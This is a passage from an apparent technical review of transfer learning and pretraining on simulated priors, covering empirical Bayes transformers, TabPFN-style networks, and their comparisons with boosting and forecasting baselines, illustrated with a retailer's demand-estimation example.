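Outside knowledge can restore that benefit. If the retailer can rank the sources from most to least relevant, the error again grows by only a logarithmic factor. Chakraborty and Maity's method adds the sources in that order and stops when the confidence regions no longer share a point. Choosing among the ranked combinations on held-out data is not enough, because the error from the comparison can exceed the oracle's entire error. Adaptation is also possible if every harmful source is far enough from the target to be detected by a simple comparison of averages. For sources that form two clusters of similar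 size, Chakraborty and Maity give a method that works up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of sources is at most of order d.

### Choosing the model as well as the data

Having to choose the size of the network can also make adaptation impossible, even with one source. Hanneke and colleagues consider a series of model classes, each containing the one before. The transfer exponent, which describes how well success on the source carries over to the target, can differ between classes, so the class that fits the source best may not transfer best.

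They construct two classes with exponents ρ_a and ρ_b, where ρ_b is smaller, but the learner does not know which class has which exponent. With n source observations, an oracle would choose the class with exponent ρ_b and have an error of order n^(−1/ρ_b). For any other learner, there is a case in which the error is of order n^(−1/ρ_a) with probability at least 1/8. The reason is that the answer depends on a few rare kinds of input, and with probability at least 7/8 neither sample contains an observation that would settle it.

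Suppose there are a million source observations, 100 target observations, and exponents of 2 and 1. Ignoring constants, the target data alone give an error of about 0.01, a learner without outside knowledge can guarantee about 0.001, and the oracle reaches 0.000001. The source data still help, but the learner can't guarantee most of their potential benefit. Larger values of ρ_a make the gap between the learner's guarantee and the oracle's error arbitrarily wide.

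These are worst cases, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether realistic assumptions about the model classes would narrow the gap. They do show that exponents can vary this way across small neural networks of different widths.

### Learning the mismatch from many related sources

Several sources can also help the retailer estimate the mismatch if they differ from one another in a regular way. Chen and Mukherjee (2026), in *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model*, assume that each source has an observed label, such as the year of its data, and that the regression coefficients change smoothly with that label. Their method first estimates the target's coefficients from the sources with the closest labels. It then fits a regression to the target data, with a penalty on the distance between the fitted coefficients and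 the first estimate.

The one-parameter case shows how strong the penalty should be. The target data again have an error of 1, and M is the pilot's mean squared error, including its bias. The best penalty is λ = 1/M. If the retailer uses c/M instead, the combined estimate has an error of

M(M + c²)/(M + c)².

This is never above M if c is at least ½, and never above 1 if c is at most 2. So the combined estimate is at least as accurate as the better of its two components whenever the penalty is between half and twice the best penalty. Chen and Mukherjee prove the same result for regression with several coefficients.

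If the retailer underestimates M, this protection can fail. With M = 4 and a penalty ten times too strong, the error is 2.1, twice the error from using the target data alone. The retailer cannot estimate M accurately enough from the target data when the mismatch is close to the noise level. Chen and Mukherjee instead estimate the pilot's bias from how the coefficients change across the sources. For example, if demand rose steadily over the past five seasons, that trend gives some idea of how far last season's figures will be from next season's.

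They prove that their estimated penalty falls within the required range with a probability that approaches 1 as the samples grow, but they don't guarantee this for a particular small sample. The theory also requires sources of similar size. They split the target data between the pilot and the final regression, so the guarantee is relative to a target-only estimate from half the sample. An estimate from the whole sample would have about half that error. A retailer with records from many past seasons could meet most of these conditions, but with a single simulation there are no neighbouring sources for estimating its bias.

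## Pretraining broad enough to adapt without finetuning

A retailer with a single simulation still chooses what to simulate. So far, every pretraining dataset has come from one pretraining prior, G_pre, so the domain gap has been fixed unless the network is finetuned. If the developer draws a new prior for each simulated catalogue, the network can learn to infer the prior from whatever catalogue it receives. Its error from a wrong prior then shrinks as the catalogue grows, without any change to its weights.

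### Fixed priors and fresh priors

Zhang and colleagues draw the true means for all their simulated datasets from the same G_pre. The best estimate for one product then ignores the others, because the pairs (θ_i, d_i) are independent across products:

p(θ_i | d_1, …, d_N) = p(θ_i | d_i), and therefore

E[θ_i | d_1, …, d_N] = E[θ_i | d_i].

The second line is the rule that minimises the pretraining loss. Using other products' figures would only add noise to the estimate, so the network learns nothing about pooling from pretraining. Real products can then affect each other's estimates only through finetuning.

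Suppose the developer draws a new prior for each dataset from a distribution over possible priors, called a prior on priors. Every product in a dataset then provides information about that dataset's prior. The best estimate for product i is the posterior mean given d_i, where the prior is an average of the possible priors, weighted by how well each one fits the other N − 1 products.

In the many-products example, the developer could draw the centre of each simulated catalogue from N(m, v) and keep the spread of true means and the noise variance at 1. The best estimate is then (d_i + μ̂)/2. Here μ̂ lies a fraction s = v/(v + 2/N) of the way from m to the catalogue's average sales figure. Finetuning that stops a fraction s of the way gives the same estimate, so the excess error is again ((1 − s)²δ² + 2s²/N)/4. With v = 1 and δ = 1.41, the excess error is 0.19 for two products, 0.049 for ten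 and 0.001 for 500. A network pretrained with the centre fixed at m has an excess error of 0.5 at every catalogue size.

### One prior on priors for every catalogue

In this example only the centre was uncertain. Cannella and colleagues show that a single prior on priors can work for target priors of any shape. They study counts: each true mean θ_i comes from an unknown prior on the range from 0 to A, and the observed count follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ_i. The developer knows A and generates each simulated dataset in four steps:

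1. Draw k locations uniformly between 0 and A, where k is proportional to log N/log log N.
2. Draw k weights that add up to 1, with all combinations equally likely.
3. Draw N true means from the k locations, using the weights as probabilities.
4. Draw a Poisson count for each true mean.

A transformer then learns to estimate the true means from the counts. The experiments use N = 512, A = 50 and k = 10.

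Ten locations can replace a prior of any shape because Poisson noise blurs the prior's details. For every prior on the range, another with only about log N/log log N locations produces a distribution of counts so similar that data from N products can't distinguish the two.

Theorem 1.1 of Cannella and colleagues states that the best rule under this prior on priors has an excess error of at most

C log³N/(N (log log N)²)

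for every target prior on the range, where C depends on A but not on N. Increasing the catalogue from 512 products to 51,200 reduces this bound by a factor of about 32. No estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than (log N/log log N)²/N, so the bound is within a factor of order log N of the best possible. At 512 products, log N is about 6.

Cannella and colleagues prove the same rate for normal noise, using Chen and Wu's inequality relating the domain gap to the Hellinger distance. Their result therefore covers the retailer's model with one parameter per product, as long as the true means lie in a known range.

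### Posterior contraction

The network adapts because the rule it has learned applies Bayes' theorem to the whole catalogue. Suppose there are only two possible priors. Under the first, every product has a true mean of 1. Under the second, half the products never sell and the other half have a true mean of 2. Average sales are the same under both, but the second produces more zeros and more high counts.

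If the second prior is correct, each product multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.23 on average. After 100 products, the odds grow by a factor of about a billion. Even if the developer had simulated the second kind of catalogue very rarely, the best rule would rely almost entirely on the second prior. It would estimate 0.24 for a product with no sales and 2 for any other product, instead of 1 for every product.

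Statisticians call this concentration of probability around the truth "posterior contraction." With infinitely many possible priors, some are so close to the truth that they cannot be ruled out from the data, but these do little harm because they lead to nearly the same estimates as the true prior. The proof of Theorem 1.1 first shows that the remaining priors produce nearly the right distribution of counts, then uses an inequality like Chen and Wu's to show that the excess error is small.

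Contraction requires the prior on priors to put enough weight near every possible truth. Cannella and colleagues call a prior on priors thick if it gives a probability of at least e^(−E) to priors whose count distributions are within a small distance r of the true one. Their theorem requires E to be at most Nr². In their four-step recipe, E is of order log²N/log log N, which is about 21 for 512 products if we ignore constants. The weight near the truth can then be less than one in a billion and still be enough, because the evidence against distant priors grows exponentially with N.

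A prior on priors with too little weight near the truth has a weaker guarantee. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Ignatiadis and Kankanala, 2026) shows this for normal noise and random priors smoothed by a random amount. Its bound on the excess root mean squared error falls as N^(−1/2), apart from logarithms, if very light smoothing is sufficiently likely, but the rate can drop to N^(−1/4) if such smoothing is extremely unlikely. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many products instead of four. The theorem also treats the true means as fixed numbers, so the products need not come from a common distribution.

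### Tests against maximum likelihood

Teh and colleagues tested this kind of pretraining before the theory existed. They trained two transformers, with 18 and 24 layers and only about 25,600 parameters each, on simulated sets of 512 counts with true means up to 50. The priors came from two random families, one generated by small random neural networks and one in which many products shared the same true mean. They then compared the transformers with the nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimator, the best classical method for this problem.

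On a third family of priors that the transformers had not seen in training, their excess error was at most half that of maximum likelihood. On the hardest prior in the range, the 18-layer transformer was more accurate than maximum likelihood for up to 1,024 products but less accurate for 2,048. The transformers were also about 100 times faster than maximum likelihood, which took 110 seconds for 192 datasets of 512 counts.

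Teh and colleagues also applied the transformers to real data without retraining them. They predicted hockey players' goals from the previous season, baseball players' results from the first part of the season, and word counts in books from roughly the first 2,000 words.

| Reduction in root mean squared error compared with the raw count | Maximum likelihood | 18-layer transformer | 24-layer transformer |
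|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all skaters | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Hockey, defenders | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Baseball, batting | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseball, pitching | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Words in books | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

The transformers did better in most cases, but by less than one percentage point. For all skaters together, the difference could be due to chance. On these datasets, speed is the larger advantage.

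Cannella and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer with their four-step recipe. On 512 products, the transformer had a smaller excess error than maximum likelihood for two families of priors that differed from the recipe. They present this as a proof of concept and expect a better-tuned prior on priors to do better in practice.

They also checked whether such networks compute the Bayes rule by training transformers on just two, five or ten possible priors, so that they could calculate the exact rule. The transformers' estimates differed from the rule's by much less than the rule's own excess error.

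A transformer can also process more products than it saw in training, but it gives each one less weight. If it trained on catalogues of 512 products and receives 2,048, its estimates are close to those of a Bayesian who counts each product as a quarter of an observation. The theory predicts that the excess error stops falling at about the level for 512 products, which is consistent with maximum likelihood catching up on longer datasets. A developer should therefore simulate catalogues about as large as the real one.

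### Limits of the guarantee

Theorem 1.1 is about the exact Bayes rule, and Cannella and colleagues assume that a transformer can approximate it. Their check supports this assumption, but it only requires inferring which of ten priors is correct, which is much easier than inferring a prior of any shape.

The amount of pretraining is another difficulty. Cannella and colleagues prove that

exp(C log²N/log log N)

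simulated datasets are enough, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in N. Ignoring constants, it is about 1.7 billion for 512 products and almost 600 trillion for 5,120. Zhang and colleagues' 16 million simulated observations would make only 32,000 catalogues of 500 products.

The true requirement is probably much lower. The proof considers a learner that treats every possible catalogue as a separate problem. This learner estimates a catalogue's true means by averaging over simulated catalogues with exactly the same counts, in any order. A neural network can also learn from similar catalogues, but Cannella and colleagues leave open how much this reduces the requirement.

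The developer must also know the range of the true means. If large means are exponentially rare, drawing locations up to a multiple of log N still gives a bound of order log⁴N/N. To test the case where the range is unknown, Teh and colleagues varied the upper limit between 10 and 150 during training. Compared with training on the correct range, this raised the average excess error by 18.5% for the 18-layer transformer and 23.4% for the 24-layer one, though both still did better than maximum likelihood.

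As with a fixed prior, the simulated noise also has to match the real noise. If real sales vary more than Poisson counts do, the network will treat some of the noise as differences between products.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced, apply the same idea to prediction. Each simulated dataset is a table whose rows contain several features and a label. For a retailer, the features might be a product's price and category, and the label whether it sold out. The developer draws a new relationship between features and labels for each table. The network reads some labelled rows and predicts the labels of others. The relationship corresponds to the unknown prior, and the labelled rows to the other products in the catalogue. On a real table, the network predicts labels without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

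The best-known example is TabPFN, whose first version appeared in 2022. Its developers pretrained it on tables generated from random causal models, in which some variables influence others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of these tables at about 130 million. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) reports that the first version classified rows in tables with up to 1,000 training rows, and that the second can also predict numbers and was evaluated on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

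*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examines whether these networks keep improving as a table grows. Under suitable conditions, the exact Bayes rule converges to the distribution closest to the truth among those the prior allows. If the prior includes the truth, no bias remains in the limit. But a network learns to imitate this rule only for the table sizes in its training, which went up to 1,023 rows for the first TabPFN.

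For larger tables, Nagler splits the network's error into variance and bias. The variance disappears if the influence of any single row shrinks fast enough as rows are added. Attention guarantees this because its weights add up to 1, so each row gets a smaller share. The bias can disappear for a wide range of relationships only if the prediction eventually depends only on nearby rows. Attention gives nearby rows more weight, but the other rows always keep some. For instance, sales of expensive coats still affect the network's prediction of whether a cheap umbrella will sell out, however many umbrellas are in the table.

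Nagler tested this on the first TabPFN using 500 simulated datasets with five features and a wave-shaped relationship. The variance kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of rows, but the squared bias levelled off after about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to the one it had to predict, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher. With five features and 10,000 rows, this method uses the nearest 60. Changing the network's input reduced the remaining bias, so the prior alone did not cause it.

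### When the prior leaves out the truth

A different bias arises when the prior excludes the true relationship. Nagler's analysis assumes that the features of a table carry no information about how they relate to the labels. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that this assumption is false even for simple causal models. In most current prior-data fitted networks, the features of the row to be predicted also affect the network's inference about that relationship. This effect disappears for typical rows as the posterior contracts. But if the prior excludes the truth, the posterior can concentrate on a relationship that fits the features well but the labels badly.

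Suppose a developer simulates premium catalogues, where prices are high and discounts hardly affect sales, and budget catalogues, where prices are low and discounts raise sales a lot. The real catalogue has high prices, but discounts still raise sales a lot. If the prices are stronger evidence for a premium catalogue than the sales are for a budget one, the Bayes rule predicts that discounts will have little effect, and adding more rows strengthens this conclusion. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. The developer could avoid this loss here by simulating both effects of discounts at both price levels.

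*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in estimating the effect of a treatment. If nearly all simulated datasets have little confounding, meaning that treated and untreated people hardly differ in other ways that matter, the estimate may stay biased even with a lot of data. This can happen even when the prior allows strong confounding, if it makes it very rare.

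*Prior-Fitted Networks Scale to Larger Datasets When Treated as Weak Learners* (2025) describes one classification dataset on which TabPFN's score reached a ceiling even when the labelled rows it was given were the test rows themselves, with their correct labels. The paper suggests that TabPFN's prior may not suit this dataset, but does not test that explanation.

### The price of breadth

With a broad prior on priors, data must supply the information that a narrow one already contains. With a single product, there are no others to learn from, so the best rule uses the average of all possible priors. In Cannella and colleagues' recipe with A = 50, this average is uniform between 0 and 50. The estimate for a low count x is then about x + 1, so a product with no sales gets an estimate of about 1. If its true mean is 0.3, the expected squared error is 1.3, compared with 0.3 for the raw count.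 A manager who correctly believed that the mean was between 0.2 and 0.4 could guess 0.3 and have a squared error of at most 0.01.

In the many-products example, this disadvantage changes with the size of the catalogue. The developer again draws the centre of each simulated catalogue from N(m, v).

| Excess error | 2 products, m correct | 2 products, m off by 1.41 | 50 products, m correct | 50 products, m off by 1.41 |
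|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre (v = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slightly varied centre (v = 0.04) | 0.0004 | 0.46 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Varied centre (v = 1) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Widely varied centre (v = 100) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If m is correct, varying the centre adds at most 0.5/N to the error, which is the excess error of estimating the centre from the real catalogue alone. This increase can be half the excess error of the raw figure with two products, but only a fiftieth with 50. Zhang and colleagues' retailers have few observations per product but thousands of products, so varying the centre would add almost nothing to their error. A shop launching its first five products would gain more from a narrow simulation, provided the simulation is correct.

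Leaving the whole shape of the prior open carries a larger penalty than leaving one number open, but adding a few alternatives adds little to the penalty when the catalogue is large. If a developer mixes K families of priors in equal shares, each family keeps 1/K of its original weight, which adds at most log K to E in the thickness condition. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (2026) uses a similar argument for curves of unknown smoothness, where a prior over many levels of smoothness introduces only logarithmic factors.

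Teh and colleagues' results with 512 products are consistent with this. On priors from random neural networks, transformers trained on both families had an excess error only 0.004 to 0.013 higher than transformers trained on the correct family alone. Transformers trained only on the other family had an excess error 0.86 to 1.06 higher than those trained on both. The raw counts had an excess error of 14.8.

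A developer can also combine a narrow simulation with a broad one. If half the simulated catalogues have their centre exactly at m and the other half have widely varying centres, the network learns to compute the robust mixture estimate of the centre. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as that estimate but needs no finetuning.

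## What the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated inventory problems. They generated the true means, so they could compare every order with the one based on the oracle's estimate. Each product had a single sales figure with a noise variance of 1, and unmet demand cost as much per unit as unsold stock. They measured excess risk, the extra cost compared with the oracle's orders, on 500 new products.

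### Fifteen versions of a manager's beliefs

The target prior mixes three equally common groups of products. Within each group, the products' true means follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the groups are centred at 1, 3 and 4. The manager knows there are three groups but may be wrong about the centres. To represent beliefs of varying accuracy, Zhang and colleagues drew 15 sets of three centres at random between 0 and 5 and pretrained a separate transformer on each set.

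Finetuning on 500 products adjusted about 6,000 of each transformer's roughly 50,000 parameters and left the attention block unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared each finetuned model with the same model before finetuning. They also trained a network of the same design from random weights, using only the data from those 500 products.

Mismatch here is the distance between the list of simulated centres and the list of true ones. Before finetuning, excess risk rose with this distance. After finetuning, the risk was low and almost the same for all 15 models. At distances below about 2, the pretrained model was about as good as its finetuned version, and sometimes better. The network that started from random weights did much worse than the finetuned ones.

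The threshold of 2 is hard to apply elsewhere because the distance is only a rough guide to the domain gap. The distance depends on the order in which the centres are listed. Unless the developer sorts them first, a simulation with centres at 4, 3 and 1 has a distance of 4.24 even though it is identical to the target prior. Moving all three centres up by 1.15 gives a distance of only 2 but a domain gap of about 0.12, roughly 40% of the raw figure's excess error.

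### More products and other catalogues

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues finetuned four pretrained models, at distances of 1.41, 3.60, 4.12 and 4.58, and varied the number of products for finetuning from 10 to 700. The excess risk of the finetuned models fell steadily as the number of products grew, and all four models were consistently worse without finetuning. The result for the model at 1.41 is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where models at distances below 2 gained little or nothing from finetuning.

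It is also surprising that finetuning 6,000 parameters on as few as ten sales figures did no harm. If finetuning stopped after ten passes through the data, as in the first experiment, that limit may have acted as early stopping.

Some excess risk remained even with 700 products. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent the oracle rule exactly. Overfitting could also be a cause, since 700 products provide only about one observation for every nine finetuned parameters.

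They then replaced the target prior with four others, but kept pretraining on groups centred at 1, 3 and 4. One was an exponential distribution with mean 5, which has a long tail of best-sellers. Two were Dirichlet processes, in which most new products copy the true mean of an earlier one, so a catalogue of 500 products has only about seven different true means. The fourth used small neural networks with random weights to generate the true means.

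Excess risk after finetuning fell in all four cases as the number of products rose from 50 to 1,000. For the exponential target and one of the Dirichlet processes, the pretrained model could do better without finetuning when products were very few. Finetuning helped most with the neural-network target, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the target's complexity. But the true means for that target all lie between 0 and 1, far below most of the simulated ones. Giving every product the average sales figure would have a squared error of at most about 0.25, compared with 1 for using each product's raw figure. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting the level and spread of the estimates.

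### The missing baseline

The network that starts from random weights is the only purely empirical method in these experiments. It has 100 parameters for every sales figure, so its poor results do not show how much a retailer could learn from 500 figures with a more suitable method.

A classical empirical Bayes rule uses only two numbers from the catalogue, the average sales figure and the variance S² of the figures. It pulls each product's figure towards the average, giving the product's own figure a weight of 1 − 1/S². In the main experiment S² is about 3.56, so the weight is about 0.72. With 500 products, this rule would have an excess error of about 0.012, compared with 0.29 for the raw figure. It would therefore remove about 96% of the avoidable error without any simulation or neural network. With 50 products, its excess error would be about 0.03, well below the domain gap of 0.12 that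 results from moving all three centres up by 1.15.

The experiments therefore show that pretraining makes a large network usable when data are scarce, but not that it beats the best method that uses only the task's own data. Zhang and colleagues also left out nonparametric maximum likelihood, the classical method that performed nearly as well as pretrained transformers in Teh and colleagues' tests on real data. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on real sales to future work.

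### Tables of data

Studies of real data have used stronger baselines. For tabular data, the usual data-only method is gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. CatBoost and XGBoost are two widely used versions. Developers normally tune them by trying many settings and keeping those that work best on held-out data.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, compared the second version of TabPFN with tuned tree-based models on 57 datasets of up to 10,000 rows. They scored classification by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, then rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. With both methods tuned, the average rescaled score on the classification datasets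 was 0.952 for TabPFN and 0.822 for CatBoost, a tree-based method.

Rescaling makes these margins look large. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, a rescaled difference of 0.13 would be a difference of 0.013 in AUC. Another result is easier to interpret. TabPFN with half the training rows was as accurate as untuned CatBoost with all of them, so by that measure pretraining just about made up for the missing half.

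Hollmann and colleagues found no crossover within this range, since TabPFN's advantage did not depend strongly on the number of rows, but they expected trees to do better on larger datasets. Later versions have raised the row limit. According to its developers, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gave strong results up to 50,000 rows, and it beat trees that had been tuned for an hour when both were tested on the developers' own collection of over 100 business and healthcare tasks. That collection is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how the developers chose the tasks.

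The next version, which its developers describe in *TabPFN-3* (2026), has also done well in tests by others. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods for predicting loan defaults on 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for tuned CatBoost. But pretraining did not guarantee good results, since the original TabPFN was among the weakest methods.

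Baesens and colleagues repeated the comparison on random subsets of the larger datasets to find out how the ranking depends on sample size. They did the same for predictions of the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default, which they scored by R², the proportion of the variation that a model explains.

| | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 750 loans (AUC) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
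| Default, 30,000 loans (AUC) | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.009 |
| Loss, 130 loans (R²) | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| Loss, 4,600 loans (R²) | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.026 |

The differences shrink as the data grow, but CatBoost still performs worse throughout these ranges. CatBoost ran with its default settings here, so tuning might have reduced the difference. The small samples also came from large loan portfolios, which may differ from small ones.

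The number of rows can be a misleading measure of sample size. In another experiment, Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until they made up 0.25% of borrowers. At that rate, a dataset with 24,000 repaid loans would contain only about 60 defaults. As the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.01 to 0.035, and CatBoost fell slightly behind logistic regression, a much simpler method.

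TabPFN-3 was better at ranking borrowers than at estimating how many would default. It underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank could use TabPFN-3 to decide which applications to approve, but would need to correct its probabilities before using them to set reserves. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether pretraining causes this bias.

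In some medical studies, boosted trees have matched pretrained models once there was more training data. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) compares methods for predicting childhood anaemia in several countries. TabPFN performed best with fewer than about 200 training observations from a country. With almost no observations, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and the Gambia. With more data, XGBoost or LightGBM, another boosting library, reached about the same accuracy as TabPFN.

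In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the tree-based XGBoost clearly outperformed TabPFN-3 on two large collections of hospital records, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer data, but by no more than the reported variation in the scores. *TabTune* (2025) also reports that TabPFN models did best on small datasets, while XGBoost was slightly more accurate on large ones. These comparisons are between different datasets, so size may not be the only reason for the change in ranking.

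Pretraining on real health records had similar results. *FoMoH* (2025) evaluates networks pretrained on patients' records, using between 100 and 100,000 labelled patients for each prediction task. With few labels, the best pretrained network beat the best baseline except on rare conditions, and more labels often narrowed the gap. Two of the exceptions, a type of stroke and a type of leukaemia, each affected fewer than 1% of patients. A random sample of 100 patients would contain, on average, less than one case of each, so the model could learn almost nothing from it about how to recognise the condition.

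### Forecasting

Forecasting models such as Chronos and Moirai learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series from its past values without any change to their weights (zero-shot use). In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the crossover sample size directly. On 30 datasets, they compared six pretrained models with four methods fitted to between 2% and 100% of the training data. The simplest method repeats the last seasonal cycle. The others are exponential smoothing, XGBoost and ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts a series from its past values and forecast errors.

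On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the fitted methods at every sample size. On six, one of the fitted methods overtook it with at most 5% of the data (21 to 6,324 observations). On the other eight, a fitted method needed 20% to 100% of the data (24 to 22,177 observations) to overtake it. The table gives examples, where an error of 1 is the average error of repeating the previous season in the training data.

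| Series | Training observations | Error of best pretrained model | Error of best fitted method (all data) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts | 13,355 | 0.38 | 1.29 | None |
| Influenza-like illness | 579 | 1.77 | 2.76 | None |
| US births | 4,383 | 1.645 | 1.652 | None |
| Exchange rates | 4,552 | 1.74 | 1.62 | 91 |
| US economic data | 436 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 21 |
| Hospital data | 50 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 25 |
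| Sunspots | 44,354 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 22,177 |

The crossover varies by a factor of about a thousand. For sunspots, the pretrained model was ahead again with all the data. Jerome and Simon tried to predict from a series' length, seasonality, noise and memory whether it would have an early crossover, a late one or none. They were right for 40% of the datasets, but always guessing "none" would have been right for 53%. The early crossovers were mostly on smooth, slowly changing series, where simple extrapolation is hard to beat.

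The experiments produced one useful rule, which applies to seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations. No fitted method beat the pretrained models on any of the ten such series when it had less than 20% of the data. But six of the ten were too short to fit any method to so little data, so the pretrained models had no competitors on those six. With more data, fitted methods beat the pretrained models on five of the ten.

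These crossovers do not directly show how old a new product must be before a fitted method beats a pretrained model. Even when a fitted method could learn from only 25 observations, the pretrained models received the series' full history as input, up to their length limits. A product with 25 weeks of sales would give them much less input. Also, on ten of the 14 datasets with a crossover, the fitted method already won at the smallest sample size on which it could run, so the true crossover may come earlier.

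Many of the series are averages of up to 200 individual series. Averaging removes noise, which makes it easier to fit a model to a few observations. The sales of a single product would be noisier, so fitted methods might need more data to match pretrained models.

The strength of the fitted methods matters at least as much. Jerome and Simon did not tune theirs, and they fitted ARIMA to at most the last 200 observations. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an automatic version of ARIMA that considered at most five past values had an average error of 0.896 on 28 forecasting tasks. A simple linear model that could use up to 512 past values had an error of 0.551. The best pretrained model had an error of 0.538, which is 40% lower than ARIMA's but only 2% lower than the linear model's.

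Pretrained forecasters have improved since then. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three zero-shot models had a lower overall error on the GIFT-Eval forecasting benchmark than every statistical or neural baseline listed. A simple method can still be more accurate on individual datasets. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on the domains in the pretraining data, as one would expect if the domain gap varies from series to series.

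### Test data that the model has already seen

TabPFN-2's pretraining tables were all simulated, so they could not include any of the test data. Forecasting models train on public archives, which also supply the benchmarks. If a model has trained on the test series, its zero-shot error will be lower than it would be on new data, and the crossover will appear to come later.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) documents several overlaps between test data and pretraining data. One benchmark included three datasets that pretrained models had already trained on. On its other datasets, the best pretrained model's advantage was only between 0.3% and 14%. Another study tested models on electricity data that all of them had been pretrained on. Jerome and Simon do not report checking for overlap, and the 16 datasets on which they found no crossover include a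 widely used electricity dataset.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for 299 periods of rainfall that were in its training files with its forecasts for 300 periods from similar gauges that were not. The periods from the training files were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difference, Yang and colleagues concluded that training on the data lowered the model's loss by at most about 5% to 6%.

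A second experiment may explain why the effect was so small. Yang and colleagues continued training several models on data that included copies of test periods. Most models had to be trained on a copy between 8 and 80 times before they forecast it noticeably better than unseen data. The researchers estimate that Chronos's pretraining included each day of the rainfall records only about once, and almost never a whole test period.

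An effect of 5% is too small to explain the pretrained models' 70% lower error on pedestrian counts. It could explain their lead in three of Jerome and Simon's 16 cases without a crossover, because in those three the lead was under 5% with all the data. Yang and colleagues caution that their limit applies to one model family and one kind of data. They also cite an experiment in which training a small transformer on related series from the same period changed its error by about 12% on average.

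### Genomics and satellite images

In language processing, BERT, a pretrained model from the late 2010s, beat existing methods trained only on task-specific data by so much that finetuning a pretrained model became the default. Xu and colleagues tested whether pretraining had brought a similar change to genomics and satellite imaging. For comparison, they trained ordinary convolutional networks on each task's own data, using an automatic search to choose filter sizes and training settings.

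On 18 genomics tasks, the best pretrained model averaged 0.725. A standard convolutional network scored 0.694, but the automatic search raised this to 0.761. On nine satellite-image tasks, the best pretrained model was slightly ahead, at 78.8 against 77.9. The satellite comparison may slightly understate how well the pretrained models perform, because Xu and colleagues finetuned them themselves and got lower scores on earlier benchmarks than the models' developers had reported.

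Xu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only 20% of the training data. Two pretrained models then beat the networks trained only on task data in genomics, and one did in satellite imaging. One genomics model that was among the weaker ones on the full data was the best on the smaller sample, so a ranking from a large benchmark may not help a developer who has little data. They note that most benchmarks in these fields use far more data than the scarce-data problems that developers cite as the reason for pretraining.

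### Finetuning on small samples

Jerome and Simon's results for short series contradict the better-of-two bound, according to which a finetuned model should do about as well as the pretrained one even when the sample is too small for finetuning to help. They finetuned the forecasting models with LoRA and compared the best finetuned model with the best zero-shot one. With all the training data, finetuning reduced the error by more than 5% on three of the 30 datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series, with 52% on one with 227 training observations and 51% on one with 46.

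Updating all the weights was even riskier. When one large model was finetuned this way on at most 5% of the data, its error on the hospital series rose from 1.2 to more than 20.

Tabular models show a similar pattern. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using them without finetuning on datasets of fewer than 1,000 rows, where finetuning often overfits. In its experiments, finetuning gave consistent benefits mainly to TabPFN and one other model, on datasets with 1,000 to 10,000 rows or with many columns. Finetuning all the weights of a third model, TabICL, consistently made it worse.

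Finetuning data can come from related tasks. Hollmann and colleagues finetuned TabPFN on a set of sine curves and tested it on other sine curves with different offsets. Finetuning improved its predictions, and the improvement was larger when the two sets of curves were more alike. A retailer with few sales of a new product could finetune on sales of older products, although sales data are very different from sine curves.

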